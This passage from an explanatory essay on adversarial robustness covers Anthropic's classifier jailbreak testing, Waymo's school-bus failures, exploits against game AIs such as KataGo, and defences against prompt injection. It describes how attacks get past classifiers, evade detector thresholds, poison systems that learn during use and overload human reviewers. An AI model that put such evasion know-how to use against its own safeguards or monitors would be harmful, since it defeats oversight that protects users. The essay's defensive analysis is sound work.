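Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that blocks harmful requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved such a system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier generation evaluated requests and answers separately, while the newer versions evaluate each answer together with its request. The last two versions use a check that takes little compute to decide which conversations need a more intensive one. In the final version, the first check uses the protected model's internal activity, so it takes almost no additional compute.

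Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that work on many questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
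| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in safety is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. At the earlier generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

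The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These figures look much better than those for the filters Nasr and colleagues broke, but the tests were very different. Nasr and colleagues counted each successful attack, while Anthropic's testers had to find one method that worked on most of the questions. In addition, three of the four filters Nasr and colleagues tested were small language models fine-tuned on collections of known attacks.

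Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that work against the earlier generation of classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

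## What do driverless cars show about rare situations?

Attackers had to search for inputs that language models handle badly, but a driverless car drives so far that it meets difficult situations in normal use. Its mistakes can kill people, so its developers need to know how often it will fail in situations they have rarely seen it face.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. When *p* is small, its chance of getting through *N* trials without a failure is about e^(−*pN*), which is 5% when *pN* is 3. After *N* trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that

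$$p \le \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

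That is the easiest version of the test, because any death raises the number of miles required. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate it to within 20%.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. Developers keep changing the software, so miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. A month later, Waymo released an update that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

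### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make training unreliable. Most driving data contain no dangerous event, so they carry almost no information about how to handle one. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in a share *p* of training examples, and each occurrence pushes a parameter by an amount *g*, while the other examples don't push it at all. Averaged over *n* examples, the expected push is *pg*. The ratio of its random variation to its expected size is

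$$\frac{g\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{pg} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

If a dangerous event occurs once in a million examples and training averages over batches of 10,000, about 99% of batches contain no such event, and the noise is ten times the signal (1/√0.01).

Training would have to average over 100 million examples to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal. Real examples without a dangerous event add more noise because they also push the parameter in various directions.

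A rare mistake adds little to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. The small correction is also hard to detect, a problem called the curse of rarity. The same formula applies to tests, where *p* is the crash rate and *n* is the number of simulated or real trips.

### Concentrating on dangerous moments

Developers can reduce the noise by making dangerous events more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in a million trips, and a simulator makes it happen once in 100. Each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, but testers need only about 1/10,000 as many trips for the same precision.

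In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated cars to create rare, dangerous situations for the car under test. Their method removes uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones, so that nearly every training example is informative. The simulated cars learned which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when to make them. The team also tested a real car on closed tracks with simulated traffic around it. They report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

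The correction works only if the simulator starts from the right frequencies. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as assumed, the estimate of crashes from cutting in will be ten times too low. An event that the simulator can't produce adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on the road. A simulation of cars cutting in also doesn't measure how a driverless car behaves around a school bus.

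### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

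So two features that each made sense worked badly together in an uncommon situation. Driverless cars generally combine neural networks with rules that engineers write by hand, and Waymo didn't say in its report which kind of component was at fault. The case is therefore weak evidence about how slowly a network learns, though it is good evidence about repairing a whole system.

The explanation also doesn't cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any violations before the August release must have had another cause.

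### Did the update work?

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company installed an update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering the systems in 3,067 vehicles, which already had the update.

Lawyers for Austin's school district pointed out in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo gave assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours, and Waymo refused.

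Those five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The later ones are more informative. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, and a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) in March that the district had issued 25 tickets since August. Treating tickets and violations as the same thing gives these approximate rates:

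| Period | New violations in Austin | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 1 | 0.1 |

Holidays take about three weeks out of the middle period, leaving about five weeks of school. At the old rate, violations in that time would average seven or eight, with about a one in four chance of five or fewer. The Austin figures therefore don't show that the November update helped. The drop after mid-January is too large to plausibly be chance, but Waymo has not publicly explained what caused it.

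In early December, the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. A session in a car park can help engineers to recognise different buses' lights, but it can't provide nearly that many encounters. The whole fleet could provide enough, since Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week.

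### A wrong answer from a person

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.)

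The car responded correctly at first, but the procedure for handling uncertain cases then caused the error. Correcting the feature for priority vehicles could not have prevented it. As with KataGo's rings, fixing one way of failing left others with the same result, although here a person was part of the failure.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked about remote assistance and how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. Calculating a failure rate from a count of violations requires that number of encounters.

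### The investigation in late 2026

The NTSB added another Austin violation, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

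NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but most of the known violations in Austin happened before it. NHTSA must therefore be counting incidents in other places, or incidents that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

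The cars may have improved even though most of the incidents came after the update, because the period after it was much longer. The August release had been on most of the fleet for only about two months before Waymo replaced it. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next six, 60% would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had halved. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that account is complete, the cars have probably improved a great deal, but only NHTSA and Waymo have the figures to check.

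### Are the cars worse than people at this?

Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The safety researcher Philip Koopman disagrees, and roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they were perhaps ten times worse.

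Cameras on the Austin school district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 190 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week, about 0.8% of the total. They were worse than the average driver if they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and ten times worse if they made up about 0.08%, but neither side gives that share.

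The district's police official told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because one person may meet only a few stopped buses in a year, while the fleet runs nearly the same software in every car and meets thousands every week. But he is right that a ticket doesn't change the software. An error stays in every car until engineers release an update, which can then reach the whole fleet in less than two weeks.

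### Fewer crashes, all the same

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is much stronger. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson gave much the same figure for pedestrians, 12 times fewer.

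An earlier comparison used insurance claims, which depend less on what a company chooses to report. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. That study is only partly independent, because Waymo staff helped write it.

The injury results make it likely that driverless cars also have a lower death rate than human drivers, but the cars haven't yet driven far enough for deaths alone to establish it. A transport researcher at the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune in March 2026 that their fatality rate was already much lower. At about two million miles a week, Waymo would have driven some 170 million miles by then. Even with no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09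 in the RAND calculation.

The school bus violations hardly affect these comparisons, because none of them led to a collision. A car can therefore have an excellent average record while repeatedly doing something dangerous in one uncommon situation. The lack of collisions is also limited reassurance, because Austin and Atlanta had reported only about 35 violations by the end of March. If each violation carried the same independent risk of a collision, a risk of almost 9% would still be compatible with no collisions in 35 violations.

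Driverless cars do not always handle children near schools badly. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model, and federal investigators are examining the crash.

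### Generating the scenes that cars rarely meet

Developers can simulate driving situations that rarely occur on the road. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive scenes. It produces camera and laser-sensor data for situations that Waymo's cars have seldom or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

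Generating scenes addresses the shortage of examples, but someone still has to choose which scenes to generate and how to judge the car's response. More realistic pictures of school buses might not have exposed the 2025 error, because by Waymo's account the cars had often stopped correctly before they drove on. The cars would also have passed a test that counted only collisions. To catch the error, a test would have had to keep the bus stopped long enough for the car to drive on, and count moving past the stop arm as a failure.

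Waymo's other problems in 2026 show how varied such situations are. In May, it recalled 3,791 systems because the cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

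## What changes when someone is looking for the weakness?

Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses only as often as ordinary traffic produces them. But an opponent who knows about a weakness will deliberately create the situations that trigger it, so a rare failure becomes as common as the opponent can make it.

The danger then depends on a race. Someone finds a weakness, developers repair it, and someone finds another.

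### How much can the best opponent win?

Exploitability puts a number on the worst an opponent can do. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the value of the game, *v*\*, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. If *b*(*π*) is the opponent best suited to beat the policy *π*, the policy falls short of perfect play by

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi,\, b(\pi))$$

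In a two-player game, exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v*\* is 0. Someone who always plays rock has a shortfall of 1, because paper beats them every time. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent who always plays paper. Playing each option a third of the time brings the shortfall to 0.

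Nobody can compute *b*(*π*) for Go, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because the best opponent would do at least as well. Timbers and colleagues checked how far the bound can fall below the true value in games small enough to compute that value exactly. Against a player who made random moves, their trained opponent found 94% of the true exploitability in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc, a tiny version of poker. In a simplified Texas hold'em, it found 99% against a random player but only 69% against one who always called. An older search method with built-in poker knowledge found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always called.

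The bound can also miss a weakness completely. In chess, the same method could not exploit a program that had trained past an early stage, even though that program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. In Go, the method found an exploit that used end-of-game scoring much as the pass attack did. When an adversary fails, the reason may therefore be how it was trained rather than the strength of its target.

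Training several adversaries helps find weaknesses. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three with different methods and starting points and reports the best result among them, but only as a lower bound on how much the system can be exploited. Good results against fixed opponents don't show that a system can withstand an opponent that targets it. In *PokaiTrainer* (2026), one version of a program for competitive Pokémon held its own against fixed opponents, but an opponent that calculated replies to its particular choices exploited it in every mode of play.

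For Go and chess, exploitability has a further drawback. Timbers and colleagues point out that a superb program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues define this as the least computation that would train an adversary to win a chosen share of games. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since someone may later find one that takes less computation. The computation needed for a 50% win rate can never exceed what it took to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games. An attacker who steals the parameters can use that copy without any training.

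### How long does a system stay exposed?

Suppose each repair takes four weeks and each new variant of the attack takes one week to find. The developers start work as soon as an attack appears, and the attacker starts looking again when the repair comes out. Each cycle lasts five weeks, and the system is exposed for four of them. If *R* is the time to repair and *F* the time to find, then

$$\text{share of time exposed} = \frac{R}{R+F} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 80\%$$

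If the attacker needs one week per variant, cutting the repair from four weeks to two still leaves the system exposed 67% of the time. If the repair takes four weeks and the developers also take three weeks to notice each attack, the system is exposed for seven weeks in every eight. With four-week repairs and immediate detection, exposure would fall to 10% of the time only if the attacker needed 36 weeks per variant.

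Even these figures assume that the attacker stops searching during the repair. An attacker who kept searching would find about four variants in that time, and if any of them still worked after the repair, the system would never be safe.

The race ends only if the variants run out. Suppose there are 1,000, and each repair also removes some share of the variants that nobody has found yet:

| Share of remaining variants each repair removes | Repairs needed | Time at five weeks per cycle |
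|---|---|---|
| Only the one just found | 1,000 | 96 years |
| 10% | 66 | 6 years |
| 50% | 10 | 1 year |

How far a repair generalises therefore matters much more than how fast it arrives. If the repair time in the first row were halved, the race would still last nearly 60 years.

The Go experiments come closest to measuring *R* and *F*, but the result depends on whether time is counted in processor-days or calendar months. In the nine-round experiment, a defence took 31 processor-days on average and the next attack took 568. If both sides had the same hardware, KataGo would be exposed only about 5% of the time, the reverse of the example. But in 2024, KataGo's own developers took up to three months to train away two attacks. The next attack took 293 processor-days, or about a month for someone with ten processors. At those speeds, KataGo would be exposed for up to three months in every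 four.

Neither figure includes the time it takes to notice an attack, because the researchers told David Wu about theirs. The language model experiments mostly measured success rates and computation, not how long a repair lasts. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) also counted successes, using software agents that took turns revising attacks and defences for a simulated humanoid robot. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. When the researchers paired those 30 attacks with defences, it reached the goal in 11 of 90 runs. In the other 30 paired runs, they used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, but it reached the goal only 14 times, so some defences may have done harm themselves.

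### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo after months of studying it, according to The Korea Times. This probably wasn't another case of someone finding the weakness.

Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

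KataGo's second move in the first game was one people seldom play. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but that it made a month of his preparation useless. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, Shin followed a memorised opening of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Yangcheng Evening News calls it a flying dagger, a kind of opening that early KataGo networks handled badly and later ones trained on. The opening may have exposed a weakness, but none of the match reports says that KataGo misplayed it or describes a ring or any other known blind spot. Korea JoongAng Daily attributes Shin's win to a later attack in the centre that cut a large white group in two.

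The scores are also evidence against a hidden flaw. Shin won by 4.5 points and then by 11.5, so KataGo recovered about 14 points of the handicap in one game and 7 in the other. Shin didn't win either game by more than his head start, though a player who is ahead can give up some points for safety. Kellin Pelrine, a far weaker player, gave a KataGo program a nine-stone handicap in 2023 and still won by using rings.

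Three games are also too few to establish much. If Shin had only a 30% chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two about 22% of the time. He told reporters that he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

### Rules written by hand

When developers know exactly what goes wrong, they can forbid it. The hand-written patch against the pass attack worked at once, although it opened a smaller weakness elsewhere. A patch for rings would be much harder to write because it would have to work out which side wins the race to capture, which KataGo's network misjudges.

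An attacker can evade rules meant to detect attacks by staying just within their limits. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, the defence rejected reports of the robot's position that changed implausibly fast. A later attack reported false progress at slightly below the speed that triggered rejection. Another kept its interference with a motion sensor below the defence's threshold.

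Rules that limit what a system can do seem to last longer than detectors trained to recognise attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents with prompt injections, which its attack program keeps rewriting until they get past the defence. Retraining a detector on those injections would help for a while, but the attack program could then run again against the new detector. The two most robust defences, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent might accept a bank account number only from its user, so clever wording on a web page would make no difference. However, these rules cover only the actions that somebody has identified as dangerous in advance and limited precisely.

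### Training against many opponents

In population training, a program plays many kinds of opponents instead of the one kind it meets in self-play, in the hope that some of them will find its weaknesses before an adversary does.

One version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of policies and works out which mixture of them is hardest to exploit. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, once all three options are on the list, the best mixture uses each a third of the time and no new policy can beat it, so training stops cycling between them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of many agents with different objectives.

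Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler version as a defence. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and tag each other with light beams. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to come out ahead of a player that had trained by self-play for 25 million. It needed almost twice as many against a player that had trained with 80 opponents. But each of those opponents trained for as long as the player did, so the defence used 81 times as much computation. Adversaries that kept training still beat the defended players on average.

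Their second game, Simple Push, gave a better result with just two opponents. It also showed how extra inputs can create a weakness. At first, adversaries couldn't exploit the self-play policies. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other a symbol that had no effect on the game. With 50 or more possible symbols, adversaries learned to win by sending confusing ones, although a perfect player would have ignored them.

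Results in larger games are less encouraging. In *FightLadder* (2024), league training and PSRO produced stronger Street Fighter agents than simpler methods did, but both humans and trained adversaries could exploit all of them. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports low exploitability for an improved PSRO, but in smaller games such as Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

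Nobody appears to have tried a full population method on the ring weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible remedy, and their nine rounds partly resembled it because games against earlier adversaries stayed in the training data. The computation required would depend on how many opponents a program needs. Czempin and Gleave guess that this number depends on how many broad strategies a game has, rather than how many positions. That may be too optimistic for Go, because KataGo had to learn to defend against the ring attacks almost one at a time, even though a person would see them all as one strategy.

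### Aiming for unexploitable play

Poker programs use a more direct method, counterfactual regret minimisation, which goes through the game repeatedly and records, at each decision, how much better every other action would have done. It then shifts play towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player poker, the average of the policies from all the passes approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Timbers and colleagues report that an improved version had an exploitability of about 0.00001 after 1,000 passes through Leduc poker.

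Full-sized poker is far too large to solve exactly, so programs have to simplify it. Libratus, which did this, beat top professionals in 2017. Yet a fairly simple search found ways to exploit a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition. A program that aims at equilibrium can therefore win tournaments and still be some distance from equilibrium.

DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, without using search. It learns by self-play with a method designed to settle towards equilibrium instead of cycling. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it reached the level of human experts. Stratego has a much larger game tree than Go, so size alone shouldn't rule out trying the method on Go. But nobody can calculate DeepNash's exploitability. When *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the same training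 method to Liar's Poker, adversaries trained against the more advanced versions of the resulting agent still gained about 0.25 units per round in a small three-player game.

No one has tried these methods on KataGo's weakness. Their guarantees depend on getting close enough to equilibrium, and if the network misjudges rings, training could stop short of it, as self-play did.

Programs trained by plain self-play sometimes do very well against people trying to beat them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one that played on the public ladder of a strategy game. It came first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. These results are evidence that the program is strong, but weaker evidence that it is hard to exploit, because KataGo had also withstood human opponents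 for years before anyone trained an adversary against it.

### Limiting and watching queries

An attacker needs to practise against a system, and a company that keeps the system on its own servers can limit how much practice the attacker gets. Czempin and Gleave suggest this is one reason an expensive defence may be worthwhile.

By a rough calculation, a limit of a million queries a day could stretch the original Go adversary's training to about 123 years. The Go adversaries look ahead with 600 visits per move, and about half of these query KataGo's network, so an adversary that makes 150 moves in a game sends about 45,000 queries. The original adversary played about a million games, which at that rate would take 45 billion queries.

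Limiting how many games an attacker can play doesn't protect KataGo, because anyone can download it. Limits also fail if the attacker can practise on a similar system. The ninth adversary could beat a KataGo network it had never trained against, and Pelrine beat other Go programs with what he had learned from KataGo. He needed only a few games against each program, and any reasonable limit would allow that many.

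A service could also watch for attempts to find a weakness. Tseng and colleagues point to stateful defences, which keep a record of past queries instead of treating each one separately. Thousands of nearly identical Go positions from one account would look suspicious. However, an attacker could spread them over many accounts, and someone who already has a working attack doesn't need to probe. The researchers did not test this kind of defence on Go.

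### Learning from defeats during use

The KataGo program that Pelrine beat in 14 of 15 games had a fixed network, but letting it learn during play probably would not have fixed the weakness. At about 150 moves per game, its 14 losses would have given it about 2,100 positions to learn from, whereas KataGo trained on roughly a million or more before it could resist one ring attack. Learning from opponents also lets them choose the training data, so an opponent who knew the program was learning could lose on purpose to train bad habits into it.

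Hurried training can make a program easier to exploit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested programs that train further at every decision. In two small games, one standard method made the strongest starting policies slightly more exploitable, even with extended training time. The method is guaranteed to be safe only once training has converged, and errors at one decision add to those at the next.

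Varying the system's moves is simpler and takes less computation. KataGo spoiled Shin's plans with an odd second move, without having to learn anything. Varying moves would give less protection against rings, because an attacker can build them from many different openings.

### Handing over to a person

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if no ordinary person would reliably get a much better result by taking over at the right moment. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, since an amateur could stop the ring and gift attacks almost every time.

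Their definition includes an all-knowing observer who decides when the person should take over. A real system would have to detect that moment, and it couldn't rely on KataGo's confidence, which stays above 99% until the ring is nearly lost. Ordinary code could instead look for large closed chains and pass those games to a person or a simpler program. That seems promising for rings, but it would miss the gift attack, and nobody has reported trying it.

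An attacker can also overload the people who take over from the system. Suppose a service plays 100,000 games a day and dangerous rings occur naturally in 0.1% of them. A person would have to review 100 games. If 1% of the games involved an opponent who forced a ring every time, there would be about 1,000 more to review, too many for a staff sized for ordinary play. Human reviewers can also make mistakes, as when a Waymo remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

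### Are the defenders catching up?

The optimistic case is that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, so developers might get ahead of attackers if they could find attacks faster. Tseng and colleagues suggest searching for disturbances to the network's internal activity that make it fail, instead of playing out whole games to find real attacks. Training that generalised better from each attack would also help, and would move KataGo down the table of 1,000 variants above.

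KataGo's existing defences partly protect it against human attackers and, if it searches long enough, against the two adversaries trained outside the nine rounds.

The ninth network is more vulnerable when it searches less. At 256 visits, the first of those outside adversaries won more than 60% of its games against it after about 500 processor-days of training. It reached that win rate sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended KataGo. Better training settings may account for some of the difference, but nine rounds of defence had not made a successful attack slower to find at that level of search. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needs more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

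The pessimists can add that Go should be one of the easier games to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves, the rules never change, and good defence doesn't conflict with good play. A language model, by contrast, has to accept almost any text and remain useful to honest users.

On present evidence, the defences delay attacks and make them more expensive, but they have not eliminated this class of attack. Whether that is good enough depends on what an attacker stands to gain. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour to rent, the 293 processor-days used for the latest attack on KataGo cost about $14,000, or $176,000 including the earlier training it built on. Few people would spend that to win a game of Go online, but more might spend it to exploit a trading system that controlled millions of dollars.

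### What to ask before relying on a system

A deployer should first ask whether anyone has trained an attack against the exact version being offered, with the settings it will use in deployment. Settings matter because an attack that usually beats KataGo when KataGo searches briefly may rarely beat it when it searches for longer. The answer should include how much computation the attackers used, how many different starting points they tried, and whether they were still making progress when they stopped, because a failure to find an attack means little without those details.

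The supplier's repair record is equally useful. It should show how long the supplier took to notice each failure, how long the fix took, and whether anyone then tried new attacks on the repaired version. Replaying the old attack is not enough, because blocking a known attack is easier than resisting new ones.

Deployers also need to know who can practise attacks on the system or a closely related one, and what the system cannot do even when an attack succeeds. They need enough staff to take over from the system even when an opponent is deliberately causing emergencies.

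The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, and make somebody responsible for overriding or switching off a system that performs outside its intended use. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so a deployer still has to choose how difficult an attack must be before the system is safe enough to use.
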